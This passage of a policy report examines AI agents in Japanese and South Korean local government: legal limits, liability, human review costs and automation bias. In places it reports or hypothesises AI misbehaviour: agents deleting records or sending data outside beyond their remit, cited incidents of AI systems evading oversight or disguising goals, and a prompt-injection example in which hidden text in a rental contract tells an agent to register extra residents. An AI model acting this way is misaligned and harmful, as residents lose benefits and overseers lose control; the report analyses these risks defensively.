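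Cost could also prevent small towns from reusing these tools. Memuro considered buying a commercial service for its counters, which would have cost about 44.7 million yen over five years. The town handles about 602 changes of address and 244 bereavements a year, or 4,230 cases in five years:

44,666,600 ÷ 4,230 = about 10,560 yen per case

The mayor told the advisory council that this was more than the staff time was worth. An agent sold on similar terms would have the same problem.

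Reuse works better inside one large organisation. Kobe has turned its AI applications into templates that a section can set up in 30 minutes to an hour. By July 2026, 130 of its sections had received templates or were receiving them. These sections share networks, rules and technical staff. Kobe doubts that every small municipality can follow the usual approach of reading about pioneers and building something similar. It wants the national government or a related body to supply complete packages that these municipalities can use as they are.

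Kobe estimates that AI could save about 52,000 hours a year on writing specifications, 33,000 on internal enquiries and 14,000 on searching for documents. Together, these savings equal 1.8% of the roughly 5.39 million hours that the 2,853 staff in the surveyed sections work each year. The total could rise, because Kobe has not yet tested AI on other large tasks such as checking engineering drawings. But the city says that extending today's uses of AI would fall far short of replacing half of all clerical work.

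Some officials hope that agents will change how administration is organised. 五月女, an official at Japan's interior ministry, told another government meeting in July 2026 that AI would move administration away from division of labour and hierarchy and towards networks and agents. In the study group's version, the tasks of the residents', tax and welfare sections go into a common pool, and a coordinating program picks the ones each case needs and runs some of them at the same time.

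Agents that carry out procedures themselves would change a city office more than a village one. A village clerk who handles registration, tax and child allowance already works across sections and can remind a new arrival about the water bill. An agent could help that village most when the clerk is ill or leaves.

### What an agent may do

Ordinary office software limits what officials can open and change. An official in the residents' section, for example, can edit the register but cannot see tax records. This works because officials also use judgement about the access they have, and she knows she shouldn't look up a neighbour's entry even though she could.

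The ministry argues that this approach does not suit autonomous agents. If a town lets its moving-in agent use only the register, the agent cannot arrange school or water, and the town might as well have bought a workflow agent. If the town gives it access to the systems of all eight sections, access limits no longer restrain it much. The ministry therefore suggests adding a second set of rules to those on access, covering what an agent may do and how far it may go.

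It lists three risks. The examples from a family's move are invented.

| Risk | Example | The ministry's suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Officials cannot define in advance all the information an agent does not need, so it collects too much | While looking for benefits, the agent reads ten years of the father's tax records | Data governance |
| The agent uses its permissions for a purpose officials did not expect, and changes or deletes data | It finds a former tenant still registered at the address and removes him | Audits and monitoring |
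| The agent does not handle information safely, and it ends up on the internet | It sends the mother's medical details to an online translation service | Control of external communications |

The case of the former tenant shows why access limits are not enough. An agent that registers arrivals needs permission to change the register, and it may properly use that permission to remove someone who has left. But if it removes the man when he is only in hospital, he could lose his vote and his health insurance. A town could prevent this mistake with a conventional technical limit that lets the agent add residents but not remove them. Many rules about actions can become limits of this kind. Limits are harder to set when the same action is right for one household and wrong for another.

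One weakness of monitoring, which the ministry also mentions, is that an agent may finish several later steps before a person has decided whether to approve an earlier one. By the time an official sees the wrong removal, the health insurance section may have cancelled the man's cover. A town would do better to make the agent wait for approval before any step that is hard to undo, even though the agent then saves less time. Officials in the study group have already questioned whether checking every case saves enough work.

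As evidence of the danger, the ministry cites a March 2026 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The centre examined more than 180,000 records of AI use posted on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming, such as an AI system evading oversight or disguising its goals. The number rose 4.9-fold in about six months. These figures are good evidence that such incidents happen outside laboratories, but they do not measure how often. People are more likely to post about strange behaviour than routine success, and the rise may be partly due to more people using agents.

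The ministry's list leaves out deliberate attacks by outsiders. Japan's Digital Agency, which began giving national officials agents on its Gennai service in October 2026, warns users about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the AI in a web page or document. A person moving in could attach a rental contract with invisible text that tells the agent to register two more people at the address. The agency's 53-page rulebook requires people to check the AI's output and developers to keep an audit trail, according to Mynavi News' *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (2026). It also relies on limiting the system's functions and having a person confirm important operations. Municipalities can use the rulebook as a model, but it is designed for offices with separate users, managers and developers, and in a small town these may be the same person.

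### From procedures to policy

The ministry also gives an example of an autonomous agent helping to make policy. An official names the policy area. The agent collects statistics and cases from other municipalities, compares options, considers who should benefit and where the money might come from, changes its approach if necessary, and returns a proposal. The official might then see only the options the agent kept, whereas in the policy work that towns already do with AI, an official asks for each piece separately and so sees what each one leaves out.

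Hitachi Systems plans to sell municipalities a similar service from 2027, according to Mynavi News. It would recommend priorities for the long-term plan, propose policies, evaluate the results and use the evaluation to suggest the next policies. The company is developing it through joint research with several municipalities. A town that has never had time to evaluate its programmes could learn a lot from the service. But if the service both recommends a bus subsidy and sets the measures of success, the town needs someone else to evaluate the subsidy.

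The ministry also gives the example of disasters, in which agents might assess the risk, set priorities and speed up orders to nearly real time. In Japan, mayors issue evacuation orders, and a small town may have only one or two officials on duty when a river rises at night. An agent that monitors the water level and wakes the mayor with a draft order would be useful. In its sketch, the ministry does not specify whether the mayor would have to approve the order before it was issued.

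### South Korea

South Korean officials already have a national AI platform, but its law assistant only answers questions and does not carry out procedures. The clearest move towards agents has been in services for residents. In October 2025, South Korea's interior ministry signed an agreement with the internet companies Naver and Kakao to let people obtain electronic certificates and book public facilities by talking to an AI agent. They planned to begin with a trial around the end of that year. Issuing a certificate is a much safer first task than changing an address because it does not alter the register.

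An agent that handles moving-in procedures would also have less to do in South Korea, where people report a move once, to the new municipality, and can normally do so online. A shrinking county's harder work is welfare visits and complaints. An agent could arrange the paperwork for these, but someone still has to go and look. The South Korean newspaper Asia Today expects the Japanese pilots, and Japan's standards for security and responsibility, to serve as a comparison for South Korean local governments that are also losing people and staff.

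## What does the law allow a machine to decide?

If an AI agent awarded a family its child allowance, a court might have to decide whether the award was valid, and someone would have to answer for any mistake in the amount. Whether an AI could be mayor or vote on a budget is a largely separate question that depends on election law and the constitution. Japan and South Korea have similar rules on mayors and budgets, but their rules on automated decisions about individuals differ.

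### Japan's duty to give reasons

Japan has no general law that permits or forbids fully automated administrative dispositions. Its Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 instead sets duties that apply however an office reaches its decision:

- The office must set criteria for judging applications, make them as specific as possible and publish them.
- If it refuses an application, it must give reasons.
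- If it plans to take something away, such as a permit, it must first hear the person's side and then give reasons for its decision.

A separate law lets people ask for a review after a decision. The 1993 act covers municipal decisions based on national law, such as child allowances. Decisions based on a town's own ordinance follow the town's procedural rules instead.

Having to write down reasons makes officials more careful and gives the applicant something to challenge. A letter that reads "your application scored 43 and the threshold is 50" does neither if nobody can find out what the score measures.

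In fiscal 2023 Japan's interior ministry (総務省) commissioned a review by six academics, and the Institute of Administrative Management (行政管理研究センター, 2024) published the results in *デジタル技術を活用した行政に関する法的課題の調査研究 報告書*. According to the ministry's summary, the review concluded that officials must stay involved in dispositions as long as AI cannot give adequate reasons. They may also have to correct the AI when a case involves a factor that past decisions did not consider, such as the closure of a village's only bus route.

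This argument for keeping officials involved would not apply to an AI that could give adequate reasons, and some already can. Legal scholars advising the ministry discussed this in October 2025, and the minutes from 総務省 distinguish between types of AI. A rule-based system can cite the rule it applied, which is a reason in the legal sense. Tools that explain machine-learning predictions show only which factors produced the result. They might show that a refusal depended mainly on the applicant's postcode, which would explain the refusal without justifying it. Generative AI can write a convincing justification, but that justification may not describe how the AI reached its answer.

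### The ministry's study group

The scholars belong to a study group on AI and general administrative law, which first met in December 2024. Its chair, the Keio University law professor 大屋雄裕, also chaired the 2023 review. A separate group is considering AI agents in local government.

In interim findings published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in September 2025, the group started from the position that officials make the final decision and keep the authority and responsibility for it. It also warned that officials may come to depend on AI so much that it in effect replaces their judgement, even if nobody intended that. Some public bodies, by contrast, avoided useful tools because they did not know what the law allowed. The group therefore proposed guidelines that would set out the legal limits and give examples of clearly acceptable uses. It preferred guidelines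 to a new law because they are easier to revise as the technology changes.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presented an outline of these guidelines on 14 May 2026. Officials could use AI for routine internal tasks without checking every result, provided that the data are accurate and someone can trace how the system works. For new policies and other work that needs difficult judgements, a person would have to examine the output before adopting it. Some tasks could fall into either category, such as the routine work of writing minutes for a sensitive policy meeting.

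For dispositions, the outline adds these safeguards to the ordinary procedure:

| Stage | What the office would do when it uses AI |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Check whether the published criteria need to include factors and thresholds built into the software, and record the instructions given to the AI |
| Reasons | Have an official check the reasons for a refusal or penalty, whoever or whatever wrote them, and preferably record reasons for approvals too |
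| Hearing | Let the person see the same documents as in a case without AI |
| Review | Use AI for support only, and leave the final judgement to a human review officer |

The ministry concludes that review officers must be people, because the law on reviews disqualifies officers who have certain connections to the case. But it reasons that an office may leave the substance of the original decision to AI "to a considerable extent", as long as the decision legally remains the authority's own, just as mayors already let section heads decide many cases in their name.

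This goes further than the draft that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) showed the group in February, which required AI output to rest ultimately on human judgement and responsibility. An office could satisfy the May version by accepting responsibility for a decision that no official had really considered. The comparison with a section head is also weak in one respect, because she can explain at a review what she thought about the case, while an AI may produce an explanation unrelated to how it decided. Members of the group had objected in October that treating a decision as human in name only does not settle who is responsible. They thought full automation was ultimately a matter for legislation, which could authorise it in particular laws and add suitable procedures.

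As of early October 2026, the ministry does not appear to have published the finished administrative-law guidelines. CADE's *Japan updates government guidelines for generative AI procurement and use* (2026) reports that the government approved a different document in June, version 2.0 of its guidelines on buying and using generative AI. The administrative-law guidelines will mainly address national bodies. Municipalities must follow any part that restates laws binding on them, and the ministry encourages them to consult the rest. A court could still disagree with the ministry's reading of the law.

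These duties would not apply to some automated results, because those results never become a disposition. An online form can block an application until every box is complete. This is convenient for most people, but a resident who cannot supply one document never gets a refusal and so has nothing to appeal. A town could also use its records to find poor households and pay them without an application. The Administrative Procedure Act's rules on applications do not cover such payments, and a family that the software missed might never know it had been missed.

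The procedure also works less well when applicants compete. According to 総務省's minutes of the February discussion, one member pointed out that a decision about one applicant can affect the others, and that many subsidies have a fixed budget. Nursery places raise the same problem, because even if the city gives one family correct reasons for its decision, those reasons do not show whether it treated all the families equally.

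### Kobe's ordinance

Kobe, a shrinking city of about 1.5 million, adopted an AI ordinance in 2024. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the ordinance and its guidelines require the city to assess the risks before it uses AI. They also ban staff from entering personal or other confidential information into a generative AI service unless the city has confirmed that the service is safe and the mayor has approved it.

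An ordinance is harder to abandon than an internal guideline, because the assembly has to vote to change it. The ministry's study group has considered a similar duty to assess risks before any public body uses AI in dispositions. But a prior assessment examines the system, not each case, so it could reveal that nursery software applies the wrong priority rule but not that an official will later lose a family's work certificate.

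A small town could quickly copy Kobe's ordinance, but it would find the assessments harder, because the person who chose the software might be the only one able to assess it. A prefecture could do one assessment for all its towns if they bought the same product. The ordinance cannot release Kobe from duties under national law, so a favourable assessment would not excuse the city from giving reasons for a refusal.

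### South Korea's Article 20

South Korea's General Act on Public Administration, which took effect on 23 March 2021, explicitly addresses automated decisions. The Ministry of Government Legislation (법제처, 2021) calls it the country's first basic law on public administration. Article 20 allows an administrative authority to issue a disposition through a fully automated system, including one that uses AI, as provided by statute, unless the disposition involves discretion.

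Article 20 requires a statute for automated decisions, so it does not authorise any by itself. The National Assembly must also provide for automation in the law on each subject, and a county cannot do this by ordinance. Such provisions are still rare. The best-known automated decisions come from the food safety ministry, whose system can accept import declarations for some low-risk foods without an official.

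Article 20's ban on automating discretionary decisions resembles German law, which allows automated decisions only where the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of judgement", meaning room to interpret a vague legal term. Article 20 mentions only discretion. A lawyer could therefore argue that a machine may decide whether a household is in "difficulty", because the authority has no discretion over whether to pay a household that qualifies. The argument would probably fail, because South Korean courts often treat this kind of judgement as discretion.

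Article 20 applies only to fully automated systems, so a county official can already use AI to prepare a decision, even one that involves discretion, and then approve it. The article does not define how much the official must do. If one click to approve a list of 500 names counts as human involvement, the county can avoid needing a statute while changing very little. The article's wording cannot ensure that officials check what they approve.

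South Korea's privacy law lets people object to a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. But the English text of the law in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision* excludes government agencies' automatic dispositions under Article 20. A resident may therefore have a more specific right against an online lender than against a county, though she could still use ordinary remedies against the county, such as an administrative appeal or a lawsuit. *디지털 시대의 행정절차법*, an article in Sookmyung Women's University's repository, argues that the Administrative Procedures Act needs systematic revision to deal with automated decisions.

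South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adds duties but does not authorise automated dispositions. Its definition of "high-impact" AI includes systems used in public bodies' decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a public service. Operators of high-impact AI must manage its risks, be able to explain its results as far as technically possible, arrange human supervision and keep records. Operators must also tell users in advance if a service relies on high-impact or generative AI. A public body that wants to use a high-impact product must give priority to those that have been assessed for their effects on basic rights.

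Most of these duties fall on operators, the businesses and other bodies that develop AI or offer services with it. A public body can be an operator, but a county that only uses a purchased tool in its office may count as a user instead. Changnyeong, a shrinking county of about 56,000 people, would more likely count as an operator for the AI guide it planned to offer residents. The government has also said it will not impose fines for at least the first year, so the act's practical effect on counties is still uncertain.

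### A child allowance and a claim for public assistance

A Japanese family with children aged one and five receives 25,000 yen a month in child allowance, 15,000 for the younger child and 10,000 for the older, whatever its income. Rule-based software could calculate this, cite the rule, and prepare reasons if the family did not qualify. The ministry's May outline would allow an office to leave most of this work to AI. An official would still check the reasons for any refusal, and a human review officer would consider any complaint.

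It is less clear whether a Japanese municipality could pay the allowance without involving an official. The outline suggests it could, but no statute expressly permits it, and members of the study group would prefer legislation. In practice, a town would gain little from removing officials entirely, because it could have software process routine approvals and send refusals and unusual cases to staff. This would save most of the time that full automation would, with much less legal risk.

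South Korea also pays a child allowance under fixed rules, so the exception for discretionary decisions should not prevent full automation. But Article 20 still requires a statute to authorize it, and the child allowance law does not appear to do so. Until it does, an official must take part in the decision. The National Assembly could authorize full automation with a short amendment.

Even a fixed allowance can involve disputed facts. When parents separate, both may claim that the child lives with them, and somebody has to decide whose account is true. A statute could deal with this by automating only applications whose facts match existing records.

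Public assistance leaves much more to judgement. In Japan, recipients normally have to give up a car, but an office can let them keep one in some circumstances, such as commuting from a remote area with hardly any public transport. Suppose a woman in a mountain village needs her car for a part-time job and the bus runs twice a day. AI can find the rule, the timetable and similar cases, but someone must still decide whether her journey is difficult enough and whether the job is likely to help her support herself.

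The welfare office must also give her written reasons. AI could draft them, but under the outline an official should still consider the facts and check the draft. If the case goes to court, Japanese judges generally respect an office's discretion, but they examine whether it ignored something important or relied on something irrelevant. The office may lose even a defensible case if it cannot explain why the AI gave little weight to the bus timetable.

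A South Korean municipality could use AI to prepare a decision on the basic livelihood benefit. Many applications depend on income and asset rules, but some require officials to judge a family's real circumstances. Article 20 would prevent a fully automated decision wherever that judgement amounts to discretion. The benefit law also has no general provision for automation, so at present the municipality could not fully automate even the simple applications.

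### Who answers for a mistake

Japan's outline treats an AI agent like a member of staff who helps the authority. An official sets the goal that starts the work, and the legal effects and liability fall on the public body. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications therefore sees no need for a new law making the agent the authority's representative. But when the ministry's other study group began work in July, the ministry still listed responsibility for what AI does as an issue to discuss.

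Existing law covers the ordinary case quite well. If an official in either country unlawfully causes a loss, intentionally or through negligence, the public body must pay compensation. It can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A clerk who approves a plausible but wrong AI calculation will therefore rarely have to pay personally. The AI cannot pay either, because it has no legal personality and owns nothing.

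Negligence is harder to apply when nobody could reasonably have noticed the error. Suppose a town tests its software properly, but an unusual combination of dates still costs a family three months of allowance. The family can ask the town to correct the decision and pay the missing money. But it may not recover the interest on a loan it took out in the meantime, because no official was careless. A statute could make public bodies liable for automated errors without proof of negligence. This would be fairer to residents, though a small town might want insurance.

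The standard of care may also rise. One member of the administrative-law group argued in February that once a particular AI becomes standard, people will expect the quality of work it makes possible. A village that checks records by hand might then have to explain why it missed something that its neighbour's software would have found. This would be harsh if the village could not afford the software, and a court would have to consider what was reasonable for a place of its size.

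A town that pays compensation may have a claim against its supplier, depending on the contract. Tokyo, which is growing and has about 14 million people, told its offices in March 2026 guidelines to settle who is responsible for what before they buy AI. A town using a free service on standard terms has much less power to negotiate. According to minutes from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), the administrative-law group heard in August 2025 that responsibility can already become unclear when public bodies exchange information, and that AI could make this worse. The same systems could also record each exchange, making errors easier to trace.

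Those records take work and storage. The May outline suggests keeping the AI's inputs and outputs, the criteria it applied and the reasons for the result, but the ministry does not want this to create much more work than making the decision without AI would. For a town with one IT official, a shared platform that logs these records automatically would be the only realistic way to keep them.

### Mayors, budgets and ordinances

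An AI cannot stand for election in either country because it has no citizenship, age or residence in the legal sense. In Japan, candidates for mayor or a municipal assembly must be citizens aged at least 25. Assembly candidates must also have lived in the municipality for three months, but candidates for mayor may come from elsewhere. In South Korea, candidates for municipal head or council must be citizens aged at least 18 who have been registered residents for 60 days.

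Most of these conditions are in ordinary statutes, which a parliament could change. The constitutions are more of an obstacle. Article 93 of Japan's constitution requires local governments to have assemblies, and requires residents to elect both the assembly members and the head of the local government directly. An appointed AI mayor would therefore need a constitutional amendment. A court would probably also reject a statute that allowed an AI to stand for election. Article 93 does not explicitly require the winner to be human, but other articles treat public officials as people who serve the community and must uphold the constitution.

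South Korea's constitution requires elected local councils but leaves the method of choosing municipal heads to statute. The National Assembly might be able to let councils choose them, for example. But the Constitutional Court held in 2016 that voting for local heads is a constitutional right. A law letting councils choose the head could therefore face a challenge, and a law making an AI the head would certainly face one.

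In both countries, the assembly must vote on budgets and ordinances, and only the head can submit the main budget. Japanese assemblies can amend the budget as long as they do not take over the head's power to propose it. South Korean councils need the head's consent to increase spending. A town cannot avoid these steps with an ordinance that makes an AI's budget binding, because national law gives these powers to the head and the assembly.

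Local leaders can make some decisions without a prior vote. If there is no time to convene the assembly, a Japanese mayor can make certain decisions in its place, including on a budget, but must report them at the next meeting and ask for approval. South Korean heads of local government have a narrower emergency power, and their decision lapses if the council refuses approval. In both cases a person makes the decision, though nothing prevents that person from signing a draft written by an AI.

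Japanese law protects long-term plans less than budgets. Until 2011, it required every municipality to put the basic framework of its plan to an assembly vote. Now each municipality can choose whether to require one. In Nishiawakura, a shrinking village of about 1,300 people, the assembly passed the plan adopted in 2021. In a town without such a requirement, the mayor could adopt a plan written largely by AI, and the assembly would vote only on the budgets and ordinances needed to carry it out.

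The table shows how much law each change would require. If nobody has attempted a change, its entry is a judgement about how courts would probably respond.

| Change | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor proposes an AI-written budget and the assembly passes it unchanged | Practice alone | Practice alone |
| AI prepares a benefit decision and an official approves it | Practice alone | Practice alone |
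| AI awards a fixed benefit with no official involved | Unsettled, but a statute would be safer | New statute |
| AI alone decides a claim that involves discretion | Probably a new statute | New statute that makes an exception to Article 20 |
| A budget takes effect without the assembly's approval, outside existing exceptions | New statute, with possible constitutional objections | New statute, with possible constitutional objections |
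| An unelected AI becomes mayor | Constitutional amendment | New statute at least, and probably a constitutional amendment |

Changes that need no new law are the hardest for residents to notice. A bill to automate child allowances would go through parliament, where members could ask about errors and appeals. A mayor who starts to accept every AI recommendation does not have to announce it. An assembly member who asks an AI how to vote does not have to announce it either, because the law requires members to cast their own votes but does not control how they decide.

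## Can a small staff check what the AI does?

Officials can correct an AI system's mistakes only if they find them, and looking for them takes time the system was supposed to save. At the July 2026 meeting of the study group on AI in Japanese local government, one participant argued that having staff check every case would not save enough labour and that municipalities need to strike a balance, according to minutes from Japan's interior ministry. Another said it is hard to cut back on checks because public bodies have legal duties when they take away a benefit or impose a penalty, so they should think carefully about how far to use AI whose results are hard to explain. The ministry still lists the right level of human involvement as an open question.

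### What review costs

In a hypothetical municipality, AI prepares 4,000 benefit decisions a year, and 2% of them, or 80, are wrong. An official takes ten minutes to review a case and notices 80% of the errors in the cases she reviews.

| Cases reviewed | Hours a year | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 667 | 64 | 16 |
| A random 10% | 67 | about 6 | about 74 |
| The 400 most unusual, if they contain half the errors | 67 | 32 | 48 |

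Reviewing every case takes a little over a third of one official's working year. Checking a random sample takes much less time, but staff still spend about ten hours for each error they catch. Choosing unusual cases, such as those involving children of separated parents, works better if staff know where the AI tends to go wrong. But this misses mistakes in cases that everyone thinks are easy, so a municipality also needs to check a small random sample.

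Whether full review is worthwhile depends on how long the work took before. If officials used to spend 30 minutes on each case, or 2,000 hours in total, they still save 1,333 hours when they spend ten minutes checking each one. If they used to spend 12 minutes, they save only 133 hours. Looking up a child's age hardly takes longer than checking that the AI looked it up correctly, so full review removes most of the saving on simple work, which is also the easiest to automate. The AI saves more time on long files, but ten minutes may not be enough to check them. To find out what a summary of an hour-long interview left out, an official has to go back to the transcript.

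The 80% catch rate is the least certain number in the example. The official finds something to correct about once every ten hours of reviewing, so her attention may drift. If she catches only half the errors, 40 remain instead of 16, and the review takes just as long. A municipality could measure her catch rate by adding 20 old cases with known mistakes to her queue and counting how many she finds. Somebody would need to remove those cases before the notices go out.

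Most small towns have far fewer cases. Memuro, a slowly shrinking Hokkaidō town of 17,517 people, handles about 846 changes of address and bereavements a year. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 141 hours, or about 35 minutes per working day. A small town can therefore check every case in one service, but the same few people would soon run out of time if AI spread to all twenty standardised tasks.

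Having few cases makes it harder to find out how accurate the AI is. Suppose the AI gets one case in fifty wrong. A village that checks ten of its 100 cases a year has an 82% chance (0.98 to the power of ten) of picking ten with no errors, and might conclude that the system is perfect. If 40 such villages used the same software and pooled their samples, the 400 cases would contain about eight errors, which might be enough to show a pattern. Pooling works less well for errors that come from one village's own records.

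Officials who review an AI system's output will not see some of its errors. In its summary of research on automation, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem the system did not flag. If an AI agent looks for households entitled to a heating subsidy and overlooks a widow whose pension record has the wrong date of birth, no application for her appears in the review queue. To find her, an official would have to check a sample of the people the agent did not select.

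### Why a busy official approves

In Japan and South Korea, officials keep formal authority over most of these decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone in that position can lose real authority without doing anything unreasonable.

In their model, a superior has the right to choose between several projects. A subordinate investigates them and recommends one. The superior can investigate too, but this costs her time and effort. If she learns what each project would bring, she chooses the one she prefers, whatever he recommends. If she learns nothing, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although she could legally overrule him. The superior's expected payoff is:

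payoff = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

- B is what she gains from the project that is best for her.
- E is the probability that she learns enough to choose it herself.
- e is the probability that the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the share of B that she can expect from the project he prefers.
- g(E) is the cost of her own investigation, which rises faster and faster as E increases.

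If the superior is an official and the subordinate is an AI system, B is the value of a correct decision, and e × α is the share of that value the official can expect if she approves whatever the AI recommends. She should keep investigating until the cost of a little more effort equals the benefit of being informed, which is (1 − eα) × B. Being informed is worth 20% of B if blind approval gives 80% of the best result, but only 2% if it gives 98%. Better AI therefore makes checking less worthwhile, so a sensible official does less of it.

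Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who has several subordinates and whose costs depend on how much she investigates in total. The table below applies this to an official who supervises AI in one service or in five. It uses invented values of 100 for B and 20 times the square of her total effort for the cost. The percentages show how often she learns enough to decide for herself.

| Result of approving everything blindly | One service | Five services |
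|---|---|---|
| 80% of the best possible | 50% | 10% |
| 98% of the best possible | 5% | 1% |

A village clerk who handles registration, tax and three kinds of benefit fits the right-hand column, while a city can give each service its own reviewer. So the model predicts that the same AI system will have more real authority in a village than in a city, even if the village's officials are just as careful.

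Urgency has a similar effect. The less time the superior has, the more likely she is to approve without a proper investigation. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when it arrives. An official has the same problem if she first sees a case when the AI's draft reaches her on the day of the deadline.

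An AI system differs from the model's subordinate, who has interests of his own. He may recommend a project because it helps his career or means less work for him, and α measures how far his interests match his superior's. An AI system that gets a child allowance wrong has probably misread a form or used last year's rule. The formula still works if α stands for accuracy, but a superior's usual remedies, such as pay or the prospect of promotion, will not make the system more accurate.

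The model also includes a benefit from overload that does not apply to AI. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him less often has more reason to investigate, so his proposals improve. Aghion and Tirole therefore find that an organisation does best when it overloads its superiors to some extent. But software does not read a file more carefully when the official is busy, so the town loses control without getting better proposals in return.

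Approving recommendations without checking them is also safer in the model than in a town hall. In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, but generative AI may write a confident recommendation about a case it has misunderstood. A workflow agent that stops and calls an official when a case does not fit its script is closer to the model's subordinate, provided it detects such cases.

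Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to measure real authority is to count how often superiors overrule subordinates. A municipality could do this easily if its system logged each correction. If an official corrected none of 4,000 drafts, however, the AI might be excellent or she might not be reading them. The municipality could check by mixing old cases with known mistakes into her drafts and seeing whether she corrects them.

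### How officials respond to AI advice

The model assumes that officials weigh the benefits and drawbacks of checking sensibly. But they may rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

Public administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people are more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background,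 and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not favour the algorithm either, and they did not show the ethnic bias. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal had made the participants more alert. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm.

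These results are good evidence against the idea that officials defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. They do not show that officials check well, because people can accept too much from both algorithms and experts. A section head who used to sign a trusted colleague's drafts without reading them may do the same with the AI's drafts. The experiments also gave participants the contradictory evidence, which staff in a town hall usually have to find themselves.

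*'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. The officers followed recommendations that matched their own professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers with good judgement could therefore correct a faulty system's recommendations, but a fair system would do little to change the decisions of prejudiced officers.

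Both effects could be stronger in a village, where staff know most residents. A clerk who knows that a farmer's son moved out years ago will spot a mistake about the household's income, but one who has always thought a certain family lazy may be too quick to accept an AI's recommendation to refuse their claim. Intuition also requires experience. The senior staff who disagreed with many of a national child-protection tool's scores could compare them with years of casework, but a small town without specialists has nobody with comparable experience.

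Generative AI may be more persuasive than the systems in these experiments because its fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The Dutch and medical results may therefore both be right. Neither shows how a tired Japanese or South Korean official would respond to a well-written draft refusal.

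Some ways of presenting AI advice seem to help people avoid relying on it too much. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A draft that puts each fact next to the document it came from would make checking easier. People also rely on AI less if they have to make their own decision before they see its recommendation. This is a strong safeguard, but officials who did it for every case would be doing all the old work again.

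Staff can check every fact an AI gives them and still rely on it too much. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance to include inappropriately delegating decisions as well as accepting wrong answers. For example, an official who adopts an AI's recommendation on a public assistance claim because she has confirmed the facts in its summary has still left the judgement to the AI.

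Residents may also trust AI more if they know that a person is still part of the decision. Naomi Aoki found this effect in an online experiment in Japan on AI that draws up nursing care plans, in a paper listed in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but the experiment measured people's trust, not how well officials check the AI's work. Residents cannot see how long an official spent on their case, so approving 500 names with one click might reassure them just as much as reviewing each name for ten minutes, which would take 83 hours.

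### Three agents and one invoice

If officials cannot check everything, another AI system could do some of the checking. Kyoto Prefecture, which has a shrinking population of about 2.5 million, is testing this on invoices. Its digital section tried the agents in fiscal 2025, and other departments received test accounts this fiscal year. Slides from Japan's interior ministry describe how the check works:

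1. An official submits the invoice, the contract, and a delivery note or report that the work is complete.
2. Three agents review the same documents separately. One takes the position of the office that orders the payment, another that of the treasurer's office, and the third that of the audit office.
3. A fourth agent puts their results side by side in a table.
4. If the three agree, the prefecture treats the risk of hallucination (an AI inventing something) as low, and staff spend less time checking. If they disagree, staff concentrate on the points where the results differ.

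The fourth step uses disagreement well because it directs officials to doubtful invoices rather than a random selection. How much officials can safely relax their checks when the agents agree depends on whether the agents tend to make the same mistakes. The slides give no error rates, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose 1,000 invoices contain a fault and each agent on its own would miss 100 of them.

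| Relationship between the agents' mistakes | Faulty invoices that all three miss |
|---|---|
| No connection | 1 |
| Half have a common cause | about 50 |
| All have a common cause | 100 |

In the top row, the chance that all three agents miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. In the middle row, 50 of the invoices belong to contracts with an amendment that the software cannot read, so every agent misses those faults. Each agent also misses 50 of the other 950 at random, but all three hardly ever miss the same one. Running three agents would therefore halve the number of missed faults, when the prefecture might have expected to cut it by 99%. In the bottom row, the extra agents catch no faults that the first one misses.

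Agreement among AI agents is better evidence against some mistakes than others. Three agents are unlikely to invent the same wrong total independently, but they could easily apply the same outdated tax rule, especially if they use the same model. Giving them different roles helps if it makes them look for different things, but it does not give them different information.

The three human offices are more independent of one another than the three agents are. A treasurer may remember that the supplier sent the same invoice last month, and an auditor can visit the site. If a contractor falsely reports that it has cleared a drainage ditch, all three agents will read the same report and may well approve the payment, so someone still has to inspect the ditch.

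The same question arises in research that uses AI to sort data. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* counted reports of overreliance among 1,339 AI incidents by having three language models label each incident and requiring all three to agree. This should remove many random errors. But two of the models came from the same company, and all three received the same instructions, so an ambiguous instruction could have led all three to make the same error.

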